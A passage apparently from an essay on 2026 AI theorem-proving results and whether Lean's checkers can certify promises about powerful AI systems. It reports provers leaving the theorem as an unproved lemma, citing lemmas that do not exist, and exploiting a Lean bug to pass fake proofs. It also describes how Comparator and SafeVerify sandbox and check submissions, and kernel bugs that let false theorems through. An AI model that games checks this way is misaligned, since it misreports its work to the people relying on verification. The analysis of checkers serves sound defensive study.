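Some of the results were also less new than they first seemed. Erdős and Sárközy posed problem 12 in 1970, and several mathematicians had found partial results. After the team published its solution, somebody noticed that a minor change to the construction in the original paper would have answered the same questions. An OpenAI model independently found the solution to problem 846, and the result also follows from an argument in a 2024 paper. Erdős's own question in problem 26 already had a simple counterexample, and the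 system refuted a weaker conjecture.

Prior work on Erdős problems often turns up. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallies the entries in a community register of AI work on these problems, which include more literature searches than cases of an AI system working alone. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the problems that AI systems have solved were obscure and were solved by straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

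The proofs are short once someone has written them out in English, from a paragraph to about two pages. The variant of problem 138 has the shortest. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers 1 to N in red and blue contains k equally spaced numbers of one colour. Erdős asked in 1981 whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. The system proved that it is at least k:

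1. Colour the numbers below W(k) so that no k equally spaced numbers share a colour. By the definition of W(k), this is possible.
2. Add k more numbers one at a time. Colour each one red unless that would complete k + 1 equally spaced red numbers, and otherwise colour it blue.
3. This fails only if some new number x would complete both a red run, with spacing r, and a blue run, with spacing b. Each run must already include one of the added numbers, so r and b are both less than k.
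4. Step back from x along the red run b times, and along the blue run r times. Both walks end at x − rb, which would have to be red and blue at once.

The attempt therefore never fails, and W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k. The question was still open, although a good student could check this argument in ten minutes.

Lean proofs of such results can be far longer than the English versions. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated existing proofs instead of searching for new ones. Its three Lean files, which cover four Erdős problems, run to 3,988, 8,513 and 14,592 lines.

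### The basic loop

After the main run, the team tried the simpler versions on the nine statements the full version had solved, and the basic loop solved all nine. The full version was two to five times cheaper than the simpler versions on problems 125 and 138, but cost roughly twice as much on the rest. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic loop with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

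The ability to solve these problems therefore seems to come mostly from the language model together with Lean's error messages, rather than from the elaborate system around them. But the team chose the nine statements because the full version had solved them, so the comparison can't show which other problems the basic loop might have solved, or what it would have cost to run it on all 353.

In failed attempts, the system often restated the theorem in slightly different words as a lemma and left that lemma unproved, even when instructed not to. In others, it relied on lemmas that it described as established results from the literature but that didn't exist. A reader might well miss either problem in a long prose proof, but in Lean the gap remains visible as a `sorry`, so finding it doesn't depend on careful reading.

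### Conjectures about integer sequences

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested their system on the OEIS. They asked Gemini to pick 500 interesting but not famous conjectures from 2,649 open ones and translate them into Lean. Technical problems eliminated eight. To guard against bad translations, the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence. It then proved 44 of the remaining 492 conjectures, and people reviewed those 44.

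One of them concerns the number of nonempty subsets of {1, 2, …, n} whose average is a whole number. For n = 3 there are five: {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The conjecture was that for large n the number is very close to

(2ⁿ⁺¹/n) · (1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³ + 75/n⁴ + 541/n⁵).

Tsoukalas and colleagues suspect that much of the work was in guessing this formula. The remaining proof was tedious, and it is useful to have but hardly a breakthrough.

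Three months later, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave the same 492 statements to general language models. The models ran in a deliberately simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a display of the remaining budget. They could prove or disprove each conjecture, and SafeVerify, a tool that guards against cheating, checked the results. With one attempt and at most $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. The average success cost between $6 and $10, about the same as for AlphaProof Nexus.

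The plain loops used newer models than the one inside AlphaProof Nexus, so the comparison doesn't show whether plain loops work better than elaborate ones. Nobody reviewed the 147 statements, and some may be easier than the conjectures they were meant to express.

Adamczewski then raised the limit to $200 on a random subset of 100 conjectures. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures resolved by only about ten percentage points.

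Many of these conjectures were probably still open because hardly anyone had tried to prove them. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of all the conjectures.

### Problems chosen because they were hard

FrontierMath Erdős tests provers on problems that mathematicians care about. Bloom went through the 652 problems still open on his site and picked the ones he considered hardest and most interesting. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. This gave 68 formal conjectures. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and no human help. An attempt succeeded if it produced a proof or disproof that passed Comparator, a strict checking tool from Lean's developers.

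Four of the five models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved no conjectures. The fifth, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, resolved two. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the researchers calculated its spending using those of an older, cheaper model, which accidentally let it spend more than the spending limit allowed. They corrected for this afterwards by discarding a third solution, which had actually cost $405.

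Adamczewski and Bloom also made many further attempts with Astra, under larger budgets and varying set-ups. They are careful not to present these as a benchmark score. Over all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
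| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per official solution. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five.

These results are much stronger than the earlier ones. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of two have this property, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 for n = 4. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 also has it, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction got it down to about 0.22 · 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

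Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, claims that any graph on n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree (a connected graph without cycles) on k points. Astra's proof takes all the orderings of the n points and, in each one, counts the later points that are joined to the first. If the graph has m edges, these counts add up to exactly 2m(n − 1)!. The main step, an inductive argument, shows that if the graph is missing some tree on k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges must contain every such tree. Bloom calls the proof, which specialists had missed for six decades, "surprisingly short and elegant".

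As of August 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom knew of no existing proof of any of the 68 conjectures, but that doesn't show how much the new proofs draw on existing ideas. Bloom considers problem 571 the most difficult of the five and expects that people will need some time to understand its proof and how it relates to earlier work.

### Comparing the success rates

| Prover | Problems | Cost per problem | Resolved |
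|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Erdős statements | a few hundred dollars per success | 9 (2.5%) |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 OEIS conjectures | about $10 per success | 44 (9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | the same 492 | at most $50 | 147 (30%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 of the 492 | at most $200 | 44 (44%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68 hard Erdős conjectures | at most $300 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | the same 68 | at most $300 | 2 (3%) |

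The percentages depend far more on the problems than on the provers. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of one list and none of another, even though it had a larger budget for the second. AlphaProof Nexus and Astra have almost the same rate on Erdős problems, but AlphaProof Nexus's list contained whatever volunteers had formalised, including easier variants, while Bloom chose the problems on Astra's list for their difficulty. Problem 138 is on both lists. AlphaProof Nexus proved the variant about gaps with the four-step argument above, but none of the five models resolved the conjecture on Bloom's list, that the k-th root of W(k) grows without limit.

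A low score on the hard list may also understate what a model can do. Some arguments rely on standard results that Mathlib lacks, so a model may find the right approach but reach its spending limit while proving those results in Lean.

### When only one theorem will do

AI systems can now find formal proofs of theorems that people had tried and failed to prove, which supports the first premise in the second of the three senses of "superhuman". The successes are concentrated in a few fields, chiefly combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is mature and problems split easily into lemmas. The results offer little support for the strongest sense, because most of the proofs are short and people could follow them soon after publication. Experts may find the proof for Problem 571 harder to understand, but if they haven't absorbed it yet, that doesn't mean they never could.

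For a party to an agreement, the failure rate matters more than the successes. A mathematician who would be glad to see any of Bloom's 68 conjectures resolved can expect a result for about $10,000. Someone who needs one particular theorem can't rely on that average, because success was very uneven. Astra resolved two of the conjectures every time it tried. Of the 63 it never resolved, the researchers tried 56 repeatedly, and all 172 of those attempts failed. Spending more may not help enough. If the success rate on the OEIS conjectures kept rising on trend from 44% at $200, which is a lot to assume, getting close to 100% would take tens of millions of dollars per conjecture. The benchmarks also count a disproof as a success, though it gives people who hoped to rely on a promise a valuable warning rather than the promise itself.

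People can change a program to make a theorem about it easier to prove, but they can't change the whole numbers, so an open conjecture is an unusually hard case in one respect. AlphaProof Nexus did something similar to changing a program when it worked on an open question about an optimisation method, a procedure that approaches the best solution step by step. Tsoukalas and colleagues left the step sizes unspecified, and the system found a schedule of steps and a proof that the method converges faster with it than anyone had shown before. Designers who want a guarantee about a new system could likewise keep changing the design until a prover succeeds. This would help much less with a superintelligent system that already exists and that nobody can redesign.

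## Proofs written in prose first and formalised afterwards

The provers in these studies worked in Lean from the start, but for the largest results of 2026, AI systems first found an argument in ordinary mathematical language and then translated it into Lean. Writing in prose lets a model sketch a step, use a result that Mathlib lacks or abandon an approach without satisfying a compiler at every line, but it also lets mistakes through. In February 2026 OpenAI published prose attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a test that leading experts compiled from research questions. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company thought at least five were probably correct, but that one it had been confident of was wrong.

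### From factorials to unit distances

An early success came in January 2026 with Erdős problem 728, a question about when one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an argument in prose, and Harmonic's prover Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof.

The unit-distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is much better known. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, nearly every point has four others at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. A finer grid can have more. If the spacing is 1/√5, a point is one unit from any point two steps away in one direction and one step in the other, because 2² + 1² = 5. Nearly every point has eight such neighbours, so the grid has about 4n pairs. With a spacing of 1/√65 there are sixteen neighbours, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Erdős conjectured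 that no arrangement does much better than the best grids of this kind.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this conjecture with arrangements that violate it. Tech Jack Solutions points out that how fast the maximum grows is still unknown. The model's reasoning ran to 125 pages, and mathematicians from several institutions reviewed the result. Improve the News' *OpenAI Reportedly Cracks 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture* reports criticism that people had to extract the proof from a messy transcript and rewrite it, and that OpenAI did not say how many attempts had failed. A full Lean formalisation followed in June, and in August OpenAI published further results with Lean files.

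Some results hardly need Lean. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*. Such a counterexample is a list of explicit polynomials, which anyone can test with ordinary algebra. There is no such quick test for a claim that something holds in every case, such as a promise that a system will never do something.

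### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force such as stirring, they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up friction with the neighbouring fluid, pressure and the outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million.

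Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description, which offers four statements to prove. In A and B, smooth flows stay smooth when there is no outside force, A in unbounded space and B in space that repeats periodically. In C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, flows can break down in those two settings. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D.

Allowing a force may seem to make the problem easy. One can choose almost any flow, including one that speeds up to infinity, and rearrange the equation to read off the force it needs:

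f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u.

But if the flow blows up, the terms on the right normally blow up too, so the force is not smooth. The difficulty is to find a flow in which these terms become huge but cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes its solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. The fluid starts at rest, and its energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks as it speeds up. For instance, a ball of fluid of radius r moving at speed 1/r has energy proportional to r³ · (1/r)² = r, which goes to zero as the speed goes to infinity.

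Much of the strategy came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose method builds a blowup in layers. As Tao (2026) explains, the method starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, localised ripple on a finer scale. The existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, until the ripple dominates and can itself amplify a still finer one. Repeating this without end produces a blowup.

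Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely many smooth forces can be rough. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but their force was too rough to meet the prize conditions. The remaining step was to make it smooth.

### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI's effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They launched groups of AI agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. The agents ran on an unreleased model, which the company calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages with other agents in their group.

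Researchers steered the work throughout. They assigned statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so that either answer would count as a success. They also set easier problems, including the Euler equations without any outside force, for which nearly 100 agents found a blowup in about 50 hours. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They switched to a newer version of the model when one became available. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had received such help, which OpenAI says drew on the agents' own intermediate results.

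That group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computation at several million dollars.

GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean and verify it, less than a fifth of the time spent on the search. A less capable model could do this step. In this case, at least, finding the argument was the hard part, and formalising it so that it could be checked was almost routine.

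OpenAI's researchers could choose among several famous problems and accept either answer to this one, but people who need a particular theorem can do neither.

### The concurrent work on the Euler equations

The rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had found a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth external force, but had not solved Navier–Stokes. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises Buckmaster's account of almost a year's work with Claude and Codex, which led to a breakthrough on 15 August. A week later they had a proof that Lean accepted.

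Buckmaster called the first version written by a language model "the most horrendous I have ever read". The two men meant to spend longer on a readable account, but they published early, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, and Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers was "AI slop". This fits a pattern in these results, where a machine-checked proof exists well before an explanation that a specialist would want to read.

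Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI had taken up the problem after hearing of the pair's progress, and that it might have benefited from drafts they had kept in Codex. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before publication. It first said it could not rule out that de-identified usage data had helped improve its models, but later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system.

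In November Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed the harder version of Navier–Stokes, in which no outside force acts. The four results are easy to confuse:

| Equations | Outside force | Who | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | smooth | Buckmaster and Alpöge | 7 September |
| Euler | none | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | smooth | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | none | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 20 November |

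Expert review of these results is far from complete as of December 2026. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried". Clay's rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted, and OpenAI says it does not plan to claim the prize. Mathematicians are still working through OpenAI's argument, and a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof differs from the one in the accompanying paper. Nobody can fully check the November paper until Alpöge and Buckmaster release the numerical data that a key step depends on.

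### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI released results on a much wider range of questions from the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Its post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, presents 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems, grouped into 372 families of related results. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* puts the number of manuscripts at 719, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* puts it at 706. Mathematicians now call the release "The Drop".

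Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, and specialists will need a long time to find any because hundreds of papers arrived on one day. CzechCrunch reports that reviewers had also found shortcomings in some of the Lean files OpenAI had published. But checking a formal statement and its axioms is much less work than checking a whole paper.

Three more results followed on 26 October. One extended the Kakeya conjecture from three dimensions to any number; the conjecture is about the least space in which a thin needle can turn to face every direction. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how quickly a computer can solve certain hard problems. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI claimed only the first part of the Millennium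 problem on this theory, which is to show that the theory rests on a sound mathematical footing. TheAI's result did not cover the second part, which is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles.

The way people accepted the Yang–Mills result is the closest parallel to the treaty case in this record. OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page prose proof but gave it to a committee of five outside physicists. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. On 10 November its members said they were satisfied, but wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof. They accepted the theorem because they trusted its statement and the checker, as people who received a proof about a superintelligent system would have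 to.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came on 20 November. The Riemann zeta function begins as a sum over the whole numbers, which also equals a product over the primes p:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = ∏ 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ).

Both expressions make sense when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other values of s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½. If so, the error in the formula that estimates how many primes there are below a given number is as small as possible. Computers had confirmed the conjecture for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so checking them individually cannot prove it.

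Alpöge announced a proof in a four-page note after working on it with Claude from 6 October to 16 November. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including how long a crucial chain of mathematical transformations had to be. Alpöge admits that he is not yet expert in those parts and that his summary of them may make no sense.

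The collaboration produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge has not released them. He published the proof only as a 17-million-line Lean library. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

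Mathematicians had more confidence in the theorem after one day than they usually have in a long paper after a year. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was correct. In *The Strange, Dark Tale*, Singal (2026) describes one persistent public claim of a fatal flaw, but says that according to experts everything has held up. The Clay Mathematics Institute is deliberately slower, and its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

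Few people had expected this so soon. According to Understanding AI, Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof, and professional forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

### Formalising what people already know

Forecasts about formal libraries have proved just as unreliable. Hartnett reported in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* (2020) that Mathlib covered most of the first two years of an undergraduate degree and would probably need decades to match a research library. Christian Szegedy, then at Google, estimated that people had formalised less than 0.001% of mathematics. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said the aim at the time was software that would understand the questions in an undergraduate final exam. He and two colleagues had also defined perfectoid spaces, a recent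 research concept that required more than 3,000 other definitions, but he called this achievement a "gimmick".

Six years later Axiom Math announced that its agents had formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields that mathematicians have been writing together since 2005. Its roughly 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of Lean, or some 2,000 lines per page. Axiom had been unsure the project would work, because every chapter depends on earlier ones. Mehta reports that the company gave the agents a loose hierarchy and let them find their own tasks. Buzzard's concerns have also changed. At a Royal Society meeting in October 2026, he complained that AI companies were doing only one part of the job, because they were not checking that their Lean proofs matched the ideas in their papers.

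Larger libraries should make new proofs easier to produce, but they also increase the risk that a wrong definition goes unnoticed. A theorem's meaning depends on its definitions, and people cannot read 16 million lines to check that agents defined every term correctly. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because its statement uses definitions from Mathlib, which people had reviewed. The other 17 million lines cannot change what that statement means.

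### Certainty without understanding

Many mathematicians are unhappy with these results, even if they believe them, and complain that they have learned little from the Navier–Stokes proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes their frustration with nearly impenetrable papers and with companies that keep details secret. The Riemann proof made the complaint stronger, because hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard said. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

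Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge while agreeing that understanding is the goal. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the proof in a library of every possible book and doesn't claim to have written it in the traditional sense. Calegari wrote that a proof and an understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

The complaint is a good one in mathematics. It is a much weaker objection to the argument that proofs can justify trust, because people who rely on an agreement need to know that a promise holds but don't need an elegant explanation of why.

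People relying on a proof would still benefit from understanding it. Experts had studied the precise statements of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem for decades, but an agreement would need new statements, so Paulson's safeguard of readable proofs would matter more. A proof about one version of a system also may not apply to the next, and people who didn't know why the first proof worked could not tell whether a modification was harmless. They would have to ask the prover for another proof every time, and would have no guarantee if it failed to find one.

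### How far beyond people the proofs are

The Navier–Stokes result is strong evidence for the first premise because an AI system proved something that people had tried and failed to prove. Its speed and volume are also impressive. It doesn't show that a proof can lie beyond human understanding, since the agents extended a strategy that two mathematicians had devised and that others already knew. Martínez-Zoroa said that it would have been nice to do it themselves, which suggests that the task didn't seem impossible. Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the Yang–Mills problem, makes a similar point about the Yang–Mills result. It builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He expects the second part of the problem, where no such groundwork exists, to take much longer.

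The Riemann proof is the best candidate so far for a proof that no person could understand. Nobody has read all of it, and its discoverer cannot explain parts of it. But it was only weeks old in December 2026, and some of it is hard to follow only because it is messy. Alpöge wrote that the code "is full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up first, and he expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. Hours after Alpöge announced the proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof of the same result, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and had shared with other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still working through that draft, which, if correct, would show that people could prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI.

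## What checking costs and whether a strong prover can fool the checker

Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, so confidence in it depends on the software that checked it. The second premise is that this software finishes in a reasonable time, and the third is that it gives the right result even for a proof designed to fool it. The evidence from 2026 supports the second premise well, but in the same year people using AI systems found several ways to make Lean accept false theorems.

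### Why checking is cheap

OpenAI's search for a Navier–Stokes proof took about 88 hours and cost several million dollars. Lean's official kernel checks that proof and the one for the company's Euler result together in 11.2 minutes, using 2.5 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. These checking figures come from Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, a page on a website that runs many Lean kernels on the same proofs. The same kernel checks all of Mathlib in 33.7 minutes, or more than a hundred theorems a second. Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* warns that timings depend on the machine, but checking the proofs on a slower computer would still take far less than 88 hours.

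Checking a proof is so much faster than finding one because the proof records the result of every choice the prover made. To prove that odd numbers have odd squares, a prover has to come up with the expression 2k² + 2k, and it might try many wrong expressions first. The kernel reads the right one from the proof term. A twenty-step proof may be one of 10²⁰ candidates, but the kernel reads only the twenty steps.

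No one knows whether short proofs are always fairly easy to find. This question is a form of the P versus NP problem, one of Clay's Millennium problems. The case for trusting a checked proof doesn't depend on the answer, because people who receive a proof need checking to be easy, however hard the proof was to find.

Size has not been an obstacle so far, since even the Riemann proof took no more than a day to certify.

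### When checking becomes expensive

Some theorems have no short proof. If a program calculates a limit on proof length for each formal statement, some provable statements will have only proofs longer than their limit. Otherwise, a computer could determine whether any given statement is provable by trying every possible text up to the limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement.

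This argument produces artificial statements, and a promise about an AI system need not resemble them. But the argument does rule out a general guarantee that provable promises have proofs of manageable length, so people would have to find out case by case.

A short proof can also take a lot of computation to check, because the kernel accepts two expressions as equal if it can calculate both and get the same value. Take the claim that 2 to the power 10¹² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. A person can prove it in a few lines. Since 2³ = 8 leaves a remainder of 1, the remainders repeat every three powers, and 10¹² is one more than a multiple of three. A shorter proof is a single instruction to calculate the answer. A kernel that followed it literally would have to write out a number with a trillion binary digits, which takes 125 gigabytes.

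Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September 2026, limits each number the kernel calculates to 128 megabytes, or about a billion binary digits, though users can raise the limit. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that a compact proof can no longer make the kernel evaluate a number of many gigabytes. The limit stops a prover from tying up the checker this way, but it doesn't make any theorem easier to check. A prover whose proof exceeds the limit has to look for one that needs less calculation.

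Lean's kernel used to stop checking very deeply nested proofs at a depth that varied with the computer and the build of Lean, so two people could check the same proof and get different results. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes a fixed limit that is the same everywhere. If several governments had to check one proof about one system, they would need this kind of consistency.

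### Files that compile without proving anything

A Lean file can run programs while it compiles. It can also introduce notation, declare axioms, change definitions and switch off the kernel's check. A file may therefore compile without errors even though its theorem is unproved. For example, someone could redefine `odd` so that every number counts as odd. The theorem about odd squares would look the same but be trivially true.

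Provers have already benefited from such a gap. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, one tactic could report success for a theorem that had never properly passed the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) identifies at least three invalid proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on this fault, one for a miniF2F problem and two for PutnamBench problems. DeepSeek's researchers had reported that their smaller, 7-billion-parameter model exploited it.

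Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often this happens. They ran the smaller model on PutnamBench and listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. Some proofs had passed both compilation and a scan for the word `sorry`, but their axioms included the one that `sorry` uses. With 32 attempts per problem, they discarded 4 of these fake proofs when the model wrote whole proofs independently and 11 when a tree search guided it. With 128 attempts, they discarded 8 and 19. For comparison, a version of Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 36 of the 659 problems with the same search and 128 attempts.

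The fault was in the test software, which treated a clean compile as sufficient and did not check the axioms. The kernel never accepted these proofs as complete. The episode can also be explained without any intention to deceive. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

### How Comparator and SafeVerify check a proof

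Lean's developers built Comparator for proofs from people or systems that may be trying to cheat. As Adamczewski and Bloom describe it, the check works as follows:

1. People supply their own trusted copy of the formal statement.
2. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the submission's code can change very little.
3. It compares the theorem in the submission with the trusted statement. The two must be identical, and so must every definition the statement depends on.
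4. It lists the axioms behind the proof and allows only Lean's standard three.
5. It replays the whole proof through the kernel from the beginning, and ignores whatever the submission's own compilation reported.

Adamczewski and Bloom added another layer of isolation in their test on Erdős problems. The model worked in one container, with no network access, and Comparator ran in another with a clean copy of Lean. Only the text of the proof passed between them, so if the model had tampered with its own copy of Lean or Mathlib, the check would not have been affected.

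SafeVerify, an older tool, makes similar checks. Adamczewski ran both tools on everything Claude Opus 4.8 had submitted for the 492 OEIS conjectures. SafeVerify had accepted solutions to 147 of them, and Comparator accepted solutions to 144. Comparator rejected submissions for five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources.

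Strict checking takes longer. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, compared both tools with Axiom Math's own checker, AXLE, on 1,000 requests from the company's users:

| Checker | Median time | Requests settled within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 0.97 seconds | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 seconds | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 seconds | 93.8% |

AXLE is fast partly because it skips the replay. It checks the statement, the axioms and the use of `sorry`, but does not check that everything in the file went through the kernel in the normal way. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately write a file that gets past it.

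They found no such file among the 1,000 requests, and AXLE agreed with Comparator on all 938 that Comparator could settle. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both tools rejected the proof in 880 of those cases, so only 58 accepted proofs could have been fake. The requests also came from ordinary users, who had little reason to attack the checker.

Speed matters most during training, when a prover may produce thousands of candidate proofs at each step. AXLE has handled more than 500 million requests. At the median times in the table, running that many checks one after another would take AXLE about 15 years and Comparator about 1,500. Developers therefore have a reason to train provers against a lenient checker, despite the risk that the provers learn to game it. People who need a proof about one superintelligent system might check it only a few times, so they could use the strictest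 tool.

### The soundness bugs of 2026

All of Comparator's precautions depend on the kernel being correct. According to the Zulip Chat Archive, when Lean's developers discussed a new verifier on the community's forum in October 2025, someone asked whether it would withstand known attacks "short of a bug in the kernel", an exception that turned out to be important.

In March 2026 de Moura argued that independent kernels converge on correctness, because each disagreement between them reveals a bug that programmers can fix. Claude Opus 4.6 had also found no way to prove a false statement in the official kernel, which was some direct evidence that the kernel was sound.

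Four months later, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers fixed it in a release on 22 July. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug. Such a program already had more direct ways to pass off a bad proof, and the bug did not affect people who used Comparator. The release notes do not give the date of Hulin's report, so it's unclear how long the repair took.

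The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it.

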